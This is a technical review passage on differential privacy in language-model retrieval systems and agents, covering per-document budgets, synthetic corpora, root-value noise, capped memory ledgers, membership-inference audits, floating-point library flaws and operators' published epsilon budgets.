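Grislain's system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Zhang groups private versions of this method by whether they use their privacy budget on each answer, on each document as questions arrive, or once before any question.

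Systems in the first group can save budget by paying only for tokens that depend on the documents. Most words in an answer follow from the question and from the words before them, so a model without access to the documents would choose them anyway. DPSparseVoteRAG, which Koga and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the sparse vector technique to find the exceptions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, give a version with a pure guarantee:

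1. The software retrieves relevant documents and splits them at random into groups.
2. For each token, the model proposes one candidate without any documents, and each group votes for a token.
3. The software adds noise to the number of votes for the candidate and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the count is above the threshold, the system uses the candidate and pays nothing extra.
4. Otherwise an exponential mechanism picks a token according to the votes, and the system pays a fixed epsilon that covers both this choice and all the tests since the last payment.
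5. The answer ends when the model finishes or the budget runs out.

The random split keeps the effect of one document small. If documents were grouped by relevance rank, removing the top document would move other documents between groups and could change every vote.

An answer with an epsilon of 10 can contain ten private tokens if each uses an epsilon of 1, plus any number of tokens that use none. Half of each private token's epsilon goes to the tests and half to choosing the token. With 50 groups, a unanimous vote makes a token e^12.5, or about 270,000, times as likely as one without votes. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the mechanism still picks a wrong one 16% of the time. Raising the epsilon to 2 per private token nearly eliminates the error but limits the answer to five private tokens. Koga and colleagues' original version uses a selection method that avoids sampling from the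 whole vocabulary, but its delta is above zero.

Zhang reports that DPSparseVoteRAG usually needs an epsilon of at least 10 per answer to beat the same model without retrieval. DP-KSA, a 2026 system that privately releases keywords and writes the answer from those alone, does so from an epsilon of about 2, with a delta of 10^−4. Its advantage is that a longer answer adds no privacy loss, because writing from released keywords is post-processing.

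These epsilons each cover one answer. At 10 each, a hundred answers add up to a total epsilon of 1,000, and tighter composition hardly reduces sums of such large losses. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this approach needed a total epsilon above 1,000 to match what their own methods achieved at 10.

They also tested random sampling, which reduces the privacy loss of summaries. Each question used a fresh 10% sample of the corpus, which allowed an epsilon of about 0.7 per answer within a total of 10. The system did worse than a model without retrieval because only a few documents help with any one question, and a 10% sample leaves out most of them.

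### Retrieval with a budget for each document

Most questions need only a few documents, so most documents should not pay for most questions. MURAG, the first of two methods from Wu and colleagues, gives every document its own budget. Each answer has an epsilon of ε_q, and a document can pay for at most M answers:

1. For a new question, the software scores every document that still has budget and selects those above a fixed relevance threshold.
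2. It deducts ε_q from the budget of each selected document.
3. It passes the most relevant of the selected documents to the private answering method with an epsilon of ε_q.
4. A document without enough budget for another answer is retired and no longer takes part.

The total is at most M × ε_q for any number of questions, even if a user chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. The proof applies basic composition to the corpus with and without one document, for a fixed sequence of questions and answers. If the document falls below the threshold for a question or has already been retired, the next answer has the same distribution in both cases, so the loss is zero. Each remaining question adds a loss of at most ε_q, and there are at most M of them.

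The threshold has to be independent of the other documents. If the software instead charged only the 50 most relevant documents, adding one document to the corpus could push another out of the top 50. The displaced document would keep budget that it would otherwise have spent, and could then influence a later answer. The added document would therefore affect that answer without being charged for that effect.

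A loose threshold wastes privacy budget, because every document that passes it uses up some of its budget even if the answering method never uses the document. The second method, MURAG-ADA, picks a new threshold for every question. It starts with the highest relevance scores and counts documents in narrow score bands, adding Laplace noise to each count, until it has found about as many as it needs. Each document is in only one band, so by parallel composition this step adds just one small privacy loss per document, which Wu and colleagues set at 1.

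The experiments ran both methods on three models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Two question sets contained independent trivia-style questions, one contained chains of related questions, and one came from ChatDoctor. The methods retrieved from about 200,000 patient-doctor exchanges for the ChatDoctor questions and from Wikipedia for the other sets. At a total epsilon of 10 and M = 1, both methods beat the model without retrieval in most settings on the two independent sets, and MURAG did so on ChatDoctor.

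How often questions share documents matters a great deal. This table gives the share of the retrieved documents that were truly among the 50 most relevant, with M equal to 1:

| Method | Natural Questions | Trivia Questions | Chains of related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MURAG, fixed threshold | 78.8% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| MURAG-ADA, private threshold | 92.6% | 94.6% | 40.7% |
| Exact threshold, no privacy for the threshold | 99.4% | 99.6% | 43.5% |

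Even with an exact threshold, the share for related questions is only 43.5%, because earlier questions have already used up the relevant documents. MURAG-ADA gave clearly better answers than MURAG on these chains, but worse answers on the independent questions, where an adaptive threshold uses extra privacy budget and has little to improve.

The epsilon of 10 may also slightly understate the privacy loss. Wu and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for each method and reported the best result. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a clinic that tuned its settings on private records would have to add the privacy loss from tuning to its total.

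Zhang, who also co-wrote *Private-RAG*, calculates how quickly documents become unavailable. If each question independently charges a given document with probability p, and M is 1, the document is still available after t questions with probability (1 − p)^t. At a 1% charge rate, its half-life is about seventy questions, and it has less than a 1% chance of remaining after 500. At 25%, its half-life is under three questions. Raising M to 5 extends the half-life at the 1% rate to about 470 questions, but the provider must then either accept five times the total epsilon or give each answer a fifth of the epsilon. An epsilon of 2 per answer is well below the level at which DPSparseVoteRAG usually becomes useful.

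The documents people need most are therefore retired first. If someone asks the same question repeatedly, only the first answer may be good. Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the collection as public documents, which adds no privacy loss because they are already private outputs. This helps with repeated questions but not with new questions about the same patient. A hostile user could also cause much of the corpus to be retired by asking about everything in it. The total epsilon guarantee would still hold, but the service would be useless to everyone else.

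Zhang recommends plotting answer quality against a question's position in the stream, since an average can hide a decline. The provider also has to keep the remaining budgets secret. How often a document's budget has been used depends on the document's contents, so a message that a record has been retired would reveal private information.

### Retrieval from a synthetic corpus

The third approach spends the whole privacy budget once, on a private synthetic version of the corpus. The system then searches only the synthetic documents, so every answer is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

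DP-SynRAG, which Zhang describes, builds a synthetic corpus in three steps. It groups documents using a noisy keyword histogram, privately removes outliers from each group, and writes new documents by sampling tokens from clipped scores summed over the group. If a document can belong to Λ groups, the privacy loss from each of the last two steps counts Λ times. Adding the zCDP parameters gives a total epsilon of 10 with a delta of 10^−3, so the guarantee is approximate rather than pure. That delta is large for a collection of many thousands of documents.

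Wu and colleagues compared MURAG with retrieval from a synthetic corpus made by Private Evolution, a method that prompts a language model for documents of the right kind and privately steers them towards the real ones. Retrieval from the synthetic corpus often did worse than a model without retrieval, even at an epsilon of 200. In one setting, raising epsilon from 10 to 200 made the synthetic text statistically closer to the real text but reduced the number of correct answers. Wu and colleagues explain that the method imitates the overall style and topics of a corpus, whereas answering a question requires a particular fact. The synthetic corpus also had only 2,000 documents to represent about 20 million from Wikipedia.

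This result concerns one generator, but others face the same difficulty. A synthetic corpus can preserve what many documents have in common, such as the usual treatment for a common illness, but it has to lose most facts that appear in only one document, because differential privacy hides them. The approach is therefore better suited to questions about patterns than to looking up individual facts.

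| Approach at an epsilon of 10 | Total after 100 answers | Total after 10,000 answers | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate budget for each answer | 1,000 | 100,000 | The guarantee |
| MURAG with M equal to 1 | 10 | 10 | Access to popular documents |
| One synthetic corpus | 10, with a delta | 10, with the same delta | Rare facts, from the start |

These totals cover only the answers. Many retrieval services also show their sources, and showing a real document from the private corpus breaks every guarantee in the table. The document couldn't appear if it were absent from the corpus, so a pure guarantee forbids showing it, and an approximate one allows it with probability at most delta. This is true even if the service chooses at random which real documents to show, so citations have to point to public or synthetic sources.

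### Agents that release related values

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, often by calling outside services. The number of private steps grows because different services require the same facts or values that depend on them. A medical agent might send a patient's height and weight to one service and their body mass index to another. The usual defence adds fresh noise to each value, so every release adds to the total privacy loss.

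*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding noise only to the root values, the facts from which the agent can calculate the rest. Its system, RootGuard, adds noise to height and weight once and stores the results. It then computes the body mass index from the noisy values and repeats the stored numbers to anyone who asks again, both of which are post-processing.

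Their epsilon has a different meaning from the others in this section because they use metric differential privacy, which allows a larger privacy loss between values that are further apart. The software divides each value's possible range into 1,000 grid points, and the allowed loss is epsilon times the number of steps between two points. At an epsilon of 0.1, the privacy loss can be 1 between two values ten steps apart, or 1% of the range, and about 100 between values at opposite ends. The losses from separate releases still add up.

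The experiments used public health survey data on adult men and eight medical scores that doctors calculate from two to four measurements. A service that might be hostile asks for values over several turns and calculates the score at the end. With k root values and an epsilon of 0.1 per turn, the average errors in the final score were:

| Turns | Average total budget | Fresh noise every time | Noise on roots, equal shares | Noise on roots, weighted shares |
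|---|---|---|---|---|
| k + 1 | 0.36 | 20.5% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2k + 1 | 0.62 | 20.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| 3k + 1 | 0.89 | 21.5% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

All methods in the same row have the same total budget. RootGuard divides it among the roots, so each gets more than 0.1. The weighted version uses the public formula and population averages to work out which measurements affect the score most, and gives those larger shares. At 2k + 1 turns, it also cut the share of patients placed in the wrong risk category from 15.7% to 7.0%.

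RootGuard's error falls with more turns only because the experiment lets the total budget grow. If the user fixed the total in advance, the error would be the same however many questions the service asked. The experiment shows that a given budget produces much less error when used on the roots than on repeated releases. Anshumaan and colleagues repeated the test in 21,600 sessions with a language model making the calls, and the ordering of the methods stayed the same.

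Fresh noise can also give less protection than its stated epsilon implies, so a ledger that records only that epsilon can understate the privacy loss. If a service asks for 1/x, where x lies between 1 and 100, a small change in x can cause a large change in 1/x. Adding noise to 1/x at the standard scale can then weaken the protection of x by a factor of about 100. McSherry's stability rule multiplies epsilon to account for this kind of amplification.

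A bound in the paper's main theorem gives no information as printed, because it limits the attacker's advantage, which can't exceed 1, to a sum whose terms are each at least 1. Even without that theorem, the post-processing argument shows that the loss between two sets of root values is at most the sum of their individual losses.

*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to stored user profiles. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The software uses an exponential mechanism to replace each withheld fact with a category from a public list, and it divides a fixed epsilon equally among these facts. With an epsilon of 2 and four withheld facts, each gets 0.5, so the best of ten categories has at most a 12.5% chance of being chosen, compared with 10% for a random guess. The experiments used epsilons from 2 to 8,192. One version kept 89% of the shared facts,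 and the rate at which withheld facts leaked stayed at or below 35%. An epsilon of 8,192 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the leakage result at that value reflects the coarse categories.

### Agents with a capped budget

Post-processing alone isn't enough for agents that have to consult private memory repeatedly. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory with a ledger of pure differential privacy loss for each sensitive attribute, such as having diabetes or being in debt. The data owner lists the memories that could reveal each attribute, and one memory may belong to several lists.

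A trusted component reads the memories, chooses an instruction from a fixed public list, and passes only that instruction, such as "give advice suited to someone watching their blood sugar", to the model that writes the answers. It chooses with an exponential mechanism and subtracts the mechanism's epsilon from the privacy budget of every attribute whose memories it read. In one example, a question about dinner leads the component to read one memory related to diabetes and another related to both diabetes and debt, so both attributes must have enough budget left.

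If adding the next epsilon to the ledger would push any attribute over its cap, as happens in this example, the component returns a generic instruction instead. This adds no privacy loss, because the ledger depends only on earlier outputs. Kim and colleagues prove that the entire conversation satisfies pure differential privacy at the cap, even when an outside app chooses each question after reading the previous answers. The guarantee assumes that the lists are complete and that the software decides which memories to read without looking at their contents. Search by meaning, which many agents use, would need its own epsilon.

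A cap of 2 divided equally over 16 choices leaves 0.125 for each. If one attribute can move an instruction's score across its whole range, the better of two instructions is chosen only 52% of the time. A pure cap therefore allows either a few informed choices or a design in which no attribute affects the scores much.

The measured results are nevertheless encouraging. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey by Lin, Wang and Zhang (November 2026), cites a test with 16 fixed questions and a cap of 2. An observer trying to tell from the conversation whether the user had the attribute did no better than chance. The score for useful personalisation was 0.506, compared with 0.524 for a method that only limits which memories the model sees and 0.386 for one that masks sensitive words. The users were synthetic and the questions fixed, so the test is weak evidence of protection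 against a determined attacker.

Lin and colleagues also work out the total for an agent that improves its own instructions from private feedback. They consider a user who can't attend evening appointments. This fact may appear in the examples that the agent uses to write new instructions, in those that it uses to choose between them, and in its memory. The stages don't use disjoint data, so the losses add:

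ε = K × ε₀ + ε_v + B and δ = K × δ₀.

K is the number of private calls that the agent may make while writing, including retries and rejected candidates, and the designer sets it in advance. Each call has parameters ε₀ and δ₀, ε_v is the epsilon for choosing between candidates, and B is the memory cap. With 32 calls at ε₀ = 0.025, writing uses an epsilon of 0.8, even if the agent throws away 31 of the results. Adding 0.2 for choosing and 1 for memory gives a total of 2. The total is pure only if δ₀ is zero, and the writing method discussed, DP-OPT, has a delta above zero.

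An agent can sometimes avoid adding up the privacy loss of every retry. Lin and colleagues describe a selection method that stops after a random number of attempts and releases only the best result. If each attempt satisfies pure differential privacy, the total epsilon is two or three times that of one attempt, depending on the version. At 0.025 per attempt, that is at most 0.075 instead of 0.8. The rejected results must stay hidden, so an agent that shows each draft to the user has to count the privacy loss of every draft.

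Lin and colleagues' scheduling example also shows a limit on what any capped agent can do. Suppose a calendar offers two daytime slots and one evening slot, and the agent has stored a user's constraint that rules out the evening. An agent that always obeys this constraint can hide it from the service that receives the booking only if it also never books evenings for users without the constraint, because under pure differential privacy an outcome that is impossible on one dataset must also be impossible on its neighbour. With a delta above zero, the agent could book an evening for those users with probability at most delta.

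### Limits on each agent in a chain

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study chains in which each agent has its own secret and passes its output to the next. They measure leakage by mutual information, the average amount by which an output reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret. They prove that if each of N agents leaks at most ε about its own secret, the final output leaks at most (2^N − 1) × ε about all the secrets together. For ten agents the factor is 1,023, and they conclude that limiting each agent's leakage is not enough to protect the whole chain.

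Their bound is much looser than it has to be. They assume that the secrets are independent and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the previous output. If the agents' public inputs are also independent of the secrets, a plain sum is enough:

1. The information in the final output about all the secrets has two parts. One is information about the last agent's secret, which is at most ε. The other is information about the earlier secrets, given the last one.
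2. Once we fix the last secret, the final output depends on the earlier secrets only through the previous agent's output. Processing that output can't add information, so the second part is at most what the previous output reveals about the earlier secrets.
3. Repeating the argument down the chain gives a total of at most N × ε.

Asif and Amiri report that leakage grew with chain length in their experiments, which is consistent with both a plain sum and exponential growth.

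Mutual information does not add up when several agents read the same secret. Suppose the secret is a yes or no. The first agent outputs a random bit. The second outputs the same bit if the secret is no and the opposite bit if it is yes. Each output alone is a fair coin flip and has zero mutual information with the secret, but the two together reveal it. Pufferfish fails in the same way because both definitions average over what the observer doesn't know.

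A pure guarantee rules out this example. Once the first bit is known, the second reveals the secret exactly, so the second agent has no finite epsilon. Mutual information can also be tiny for an agent that publishes a secret in full once in a million runs, because the average leak is tiny, but such an agent satisfies no pure guarantee.

### Which totals remain useful

A finite total can still be too large to mean anything. The table compares several pure totals and the likelihood ratio that each allows:

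| Design | Pure total | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of 100 tokens, clipping width 10, temperature 1.5 | 1,333 | About 10^579 |
| 100 separate answers at 10 each | 1,000 | About 10^434 |
| MURAG, M equal to 1, 10 per answer | 10 | About 22,000 |
| DP-MemView with a cap of 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 32 capped calls at 0.025 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The first two totals are finite but too large to give meaningful protection. MURAG improves on them by holding the total at 10 for an unlimited number of questions, though this does more to bound the total than to make the guarantee useful. Zhang found no practical justification for epsilon values near 10 in the papers on private retrieval, and attributes the choice to the methods starting to work at about that level. Epsilon is also larger than 10 for a patient with several records in the corpus.

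The pure sum remains useful in designs that use private data a few times and reuse the results. RootGuard is the clearest example, although its epsilon depends on distance. A synthetic corpus would be another if its text preserved the necessary facts. Small capped calls are also promising if each one draws on many people's records. A single user's agent draws on only one person's records, so each step must either use very little of the private fact or reveal a good deal of it. For long generated answers, a designer should usually give up the pure guarantee and accept a small delta, because the tighter theorems improve most on the pure sum when there are a hundred or more small token losses.

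## Attacks, software audits and published budgets

The proofs behind the totals in the earlier sections apply to a system only if it works as they assume. Outsiders can look for mismatches by attacking the system, testing its software, or reading what its operator publishes about the privacy budget.

### What an attack can show

In a membership test, an attacker picks a target, such as one conversation, reads the system's output and guesses whether the target was in the data. Let y be the chance that the attacker answers "yes" when the target is present, and x the chance of a "yes" when it is absent. This is the guessing game that Kairouz and colleagues used to find optimal composition. With a delta of zero, its two inequalities become

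y ≤ e^ε × x and 1 − x ≤ e^ε × (1 − y).

A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the true epsilon. If the attacker answers "yes" for 40% of present targets and 5% of absent ones, epsilon is at least ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, and a provider who claimed a total of 1 is wrong. Both rates come from a limited number of runs, so a careful auditor uses the low end of the plausible range for the rate on present targets and the high end for the rate on absent ones.

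A failed attack gives no upper bound on the privacy loss. Another attacker might make better use of the same output, and some leaks are too rare to show up in an experiment. Suppose a pipeline prints a raw conversation once in a million runs. A thousand test runs would almost certainly miss it, although the pipeline has no finite epsilon.

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots y against x as the attacker becomes readier to answer "yes". Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The two inequalities put a ceiling on this area:

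1. For small x, the limit on y is the line e^ε × x. For larger x, it is 1 − e^−ε × (1 − x). The lines meet at x = 1/(e^ε + 1), where y = e^ε/(e^ε + 1).
2. The area to the left of the meeting point is a triangle of size e^ε / (2(e^ε + 1)²).
3. The area to the right has width e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and average height (2e^ε + 1) / (2(e^ε + 1)).
4. Adding the two areas gives

AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The ceiling on an attack's AUC, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), is also the probability that randomised response reports the truth. It is 0.73 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.99995 at an epsilon of 10. Solving for epsilon turns a measured AUC into the lower bound ε ≥ ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)).

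### Attacks on private pipelines

Koga and colleagues attacked their own private retrieval system, DPSparseVoteRAG, and Wu and colleagues attacked theirs, MURAG. According to Zhang, both reported AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53 at an epsilon of 10, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for retrieval without protection.

These results are far below the ceiling of 0.99995, so they are consistent with the claimed guarantee, but also with a much weaker one. The attacks detect little even without protection. The unprotected systems had no privacy guarantee, yet an AUC of 0.66 proves only that their epsilon is at least 0.66. Zhang therefore treats the low AUCs as evidence about each mechanism on one corpus, since the epsilon of 10 does not explain them.

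Both groups also compared documents in the corpus with documents from a different distribution, so an attacker could partly tell them apart by subject matter. The guarantee for DPSparseVoteRAG covers replacing one person's data, so applying it to a test that removes a document requires a separate argument.

Liu and colleagues attacked Urania with a simpler method. They created 100 synthetic conversations, including one sensitive conversation about health, and ran the pipeline 200 times, leaving the sensitive conversation out of half the runs. The attacker measured how closely any published summary resembled that conversation. The attack's AUC was 0.53 against the private pipeline, at a total epsilon of 21, and 0.58 against the non-private baseline.

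At an epsilon of 21, the ceiling on AUC is within a billionth of 1, so in practice no AUC could have contradicted the guarantee. The comparison between the pipelines is also weak. With 100 runs on each side, the AUC of random guessing has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not craft the conversations to be hard to hide, and that a more sophisticated test might do better against either pipeline.

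Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, examine what audits of language models miss. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model with differential privacy and measured how much a planted text's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose when the text was in the training data. The change was at most 0.006 in all 28 private settings. At an epsilon of 1, the guarantee allows a change of 0.46 for a text that appears once, so a change this small does not test the guarantee. They therefore lowered epsilon as far as 0.05, where the limit is 0.025. They found no violations in the eight settings where the experiment could have detected one.

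Auditors often plant a made-up secret, called a canary, and check whether an attacker can recover it. The canary has to be hard to guess. In one test at an epsilon of 1, the attacker could name four candidates and recovered an easily guessed canary 41% of the time. Guessing without seeing the output would have succeeded 35.5% of the time, and the guarantee allows up to 76%, so the result isn't evidence of a violation. With 1,024 equally likely secrets, four blind guesses succeed 0.4% of the time and the guarantee allows about 1.1%, so a 41% success rate would disprove the claim.

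Che and colleagues also planted several kinds of leak in larger models and ran common audits on each. No single audit caught them all. Some tests measured how well a model predicts a text. These tests flagged some secrets that the attackers could not extract and missed others that the attackers could extract word for word.

### Matching the attack to the budget

An attack can disprove a claimed epsilon only if that epsilon covers everything the attacker saw. Koga and colleagues asked their system, DPSparseVoteRAG, one question per target, and its epsilon of 10 covers one answer. Wu and colleagues asked thirty questions per target, and MURAG's epsilon of 10 covers all thirty answers. Asking DPSparseVoteRAG the same thirty questions would bring its total epsilon to 300, at 10 per answer.

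The distinction hardly matters at these values, because both ceilings are almost 1, but it matters a great deal for small epsilons. For example, a service might claim an epsilon of 0.1 while a thirty-question attack reaches an AUC of 0.7.

| What the epsilon of 0.1 covers | Total for thirty answers | Ceiling on AUC | Does an AUC of 0.7 disprove the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 0.1 | 0.52 | Yes |
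| One answer | 3 | 0.95 | No |

The opposite mismatch makes a system look safer than it is. An attack that uses one question reveals little about the privacy risk of a service that will answer thousands, and an attack on one daily report reveals little about the risk from a year of them. If the same person's data contribute to every report and each day has a new epsilon of 1, the ceiling is 0.73 for one day and 0.999 for a week. An audit of a renewing budget therefore needs to state how many periods the attacker observed.

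### Errors in the software

An auditor can also test one stage at a time, which reveals more than attacking the finished pipeline. Suppose a count has Laplace noise and a claimed epsilon of 0.25. The auditor runs it many times on true counts of 11 and 10, and records how often each gives a result of at least 11. With the right noise, the rates are 50% and 38.9%. If the programmer used half the noise by mistake, the second rate is 30.3%. A thousand runs on each count are enough to tell 38.9% from 30.3%.

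This test would still miss errors that appear only in the last digits of a number or on unusual data. Researchers have found both kinds in widely used libraries.

**Floating-point noise.** The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the standard way of generating Laplace noise leaves gaps between the values it can produce. Adding this noise to 10 can therefore give some results that adding it to 9 cannot. If one of those results is published, an observer who knows the count is 9 or 10 learns that it is 10. The stage therefore has no finite epsilon, however large the noise. Mironov found the flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems publicly available at the time, including PINQ.

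Mironov's remedy rounds the noisy result to a coarse grid, so that neighbouring datasets can produce the same values. Google's differential privacy library and OpenDP now use a related method that places the noise on a fixed grid from the start. Some other libraries kept the decimal noise and combined several random draws to hide the gaps. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) showed in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* that several open-source libraries were still vulnerable to a related attack.

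**Underestimated sensitivity.** Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix It*, found that computer arithmetic can let one record change a sum by much more than the theory says. Essentially all the libraries they studied added too little noise as a result. Two examples show how this happens:

- A 32-bit whole number can be at most 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that makes it wrap around to −2,147,483,648 on many systems. One record has then changed the sum by about 4.3 billion, while the noise is designed to hide a change of 1.
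- In 32-bit decimal arithmetic, adding 0.5 to 8,388,608 gives 8,388,608, because the format has no room for the half. If a program adds 8,388,608 ones and then a million halves, the halves vanish. If it adds the halves first, the total is 500,000 higher. No value exceeds 1, yet a new record that makes the database return its rows in a different order could change the sum by half a million.

They proposed fixes such as rejecting inputs that could overflow, adding numbers in a way that limits rounding error, and raising the stated sensitivity to cover the remaining error. OpenDP, which two of the paper's authors, Shoemate and Vadhan, help develop, adopted such measures. When it sums decimal numbers, it adds an allowance for rounding to the sensitivity.

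If one stage's epsilon is wrong, the pipeline's total is wrong too. In the four-stage ledger, suppose the keyword stage adds a quarter of the noise it needs. Its epsilon is then 1 instead of 0.25, and the total is 1.75 instead of 1. If its noise has Mironov's flaw, the total is infinite. The accounting software would still output 1 in both cases. An attack on the finished summaries would probably not reveal the error either. The ceiling on AUC is 0.73 for a total of 1 and 0.85 for a total of 1.75, so an attack that reaches 0.53 is consistent with both.

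### What operators publish

Readers can misinterpret a correct total if they do not know what it covers. To work out a person's total privacy loss, they need to know the protected unit, the rule for combining releases, and how often the operator starts a new budget.

*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) compared 42 deployments by companies, governments and non-profits with 81 academic papers. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic papers. There was no stated reason for the choice of epsilon in a quarter of the commercial deployments and 59% of the academic papers. The medians mix different units, although Khavkin and Toch converted repeated releases to a daily epsilon where they could.

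Several operators publish privacy budgets calculated by adding pure epsilons. Google's pandemic mobility reports used an epsilon of 1.76 for visits to public places and 0.44 each for homes and workplaces, a total of 2.64 per user per day. Facebook's movement maps used 1 for each of two metrics, a total of 2. The table extends such budgets to a year by adding the losses for someone who contributes in every period.

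| Deployment | Published epsilon | What it covers | Sum after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google mobility reports | 2.64 | One user for one day | 964 |
| Facebook movement maps | 2 | One user for one day | 730 |
| Apple emoji statistics | 4 | One typing event, at most one a day | 1,460 |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, one month, one analyst | 419 per analyst |
| Microsoft reply suggestions | 4 | One user for six months | 8 |

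The daily epsilons are smaller than LinkedIn's 34.9, but three of them each add up to more than that over a year. A daily guarantee still protects the fact that someone visited a clinic on Tuesday, but it gives much weaker protection to the fact that they visit every Tuesday. The sum grows without limit as long as the budget renews. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) quotes a practitioner who says that protection per user per day "is going to eventually become vacuous" against an observer who keeps watching.

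Tighter composition only slows this growth. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily page-view statistics with a ρ of 0.015 per user and day, equivalent to an epsilon of 0.998 at a delta of 10^−7. Adding the epsilons for a year gives 364. Adding the ρ values and converting once gives 24.3 at the same delta, but this total still rises every day.

LinkedIn's figure applies to each analyst, so two analysts who share their results could reach 69.8 in a month. A single query has an epsilon of 0.15. Each monthly release of LinkedIn's separate labour market statistics covers three months of data, so a person's new job can appear in three releases. The published epsilon of 4.8 for the list of top employers applies to one release, which makes the total 14.4.

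A lower epsilon can come with a weaker guarantee. Google tested the software behind its Trends tool with an epsilon of 6 per user, then deployed it with an epsilon of 2 per user for each query. Someone who contributes to four different queries therefore has a total epsilon of 8, more than the 6 in the test, although Khavkin and Toch describe the deployed setting as tighter.

Government releases had some of the largest budgets in the comparison, including 35.62 for the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns. But a June 2026 Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, bans added noise in Census Bureau statistics. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines expects future releases to be either much less useful or unsafe.

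A public registry could make these details easier to find. Nanayakkara and colleagues built a prototype with 21 deployments and asked 16 practitioners to try it. Its entries have three levels of detail, and the middle level requires the privacy unit, epsilon and delta. Only the most detailed level also covers how losses combine across queries, when the budget resets, whether the operator tuned anything on private data, and how the software guards against floating-point attacks. Ten of the 21 entries reached that level, and the researchers filled them in from public documents. The practitioners liked the idea but expected some organisations to hesitate to contribute, because entries take work to fill in and expose an organisation's choices to criticism.

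Google's accounts of private insights into AI use vary in what they disclose:

| Account | Unit | Epsilon | Rule for combining stages or releases | Renewal period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania experiments, from Liu and colleagues | Conversation | 5 to 17 in the main runs | Sum of the stages | None, since the dataset is fixed |
| Analysis of Gemini image conversations, from Tucker-Ray and colleagues | Conversation | At most 0.04 | One total for all published results | Not stated |
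| Recorder app, October 2025 | User | 1 | Not stated in the post | Not stated in the post |
| Talk on using Urania in practice, June 2026 | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |

The privacy loss added by renewing a budget depends on the unit of privacy. If Google repeated its image analysis every month on new conversations, each conversation would still have an epsilon of 0.04, because it would appear in only one analysis. A user with ten conversations in each monthly analysis would reach a total epsilon of 4.8 after a year.

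The Recorder entry comes from Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. A language model sorts transcripts from Google's voice recording app into topics, and the system publishes noisy counts. The epsilon of 1 covers everything one user contributes. Lagzdin and Ramage explain that developers can change the model's prompt often because the noise protects the counts regardless of the prompt. This guarantee applies to each run separately, so if developers ran ten prompts over the same transcripts at an epsilon of 1 each, the user's total epsilon would be 10. The post refers readers to a whitepaper and a public configuration file for technical details.

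Outsiders can check more of this system than of most others. The processing runs in protected hardware, which lets them confirm that Google runs the code it published, apart from known weaknesses in that hardware. They can then search the code for errors like those reported by Mironov and by Casacuberta and colleagues. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced externally verifiable guarantees for federated learning as well. According to its abstract, the Urania talk *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) discusses operational challenges in real settings. For a service that summarises conversations continuously, one of those challenges is choosing a renewal period and publishing it with the epsilon.
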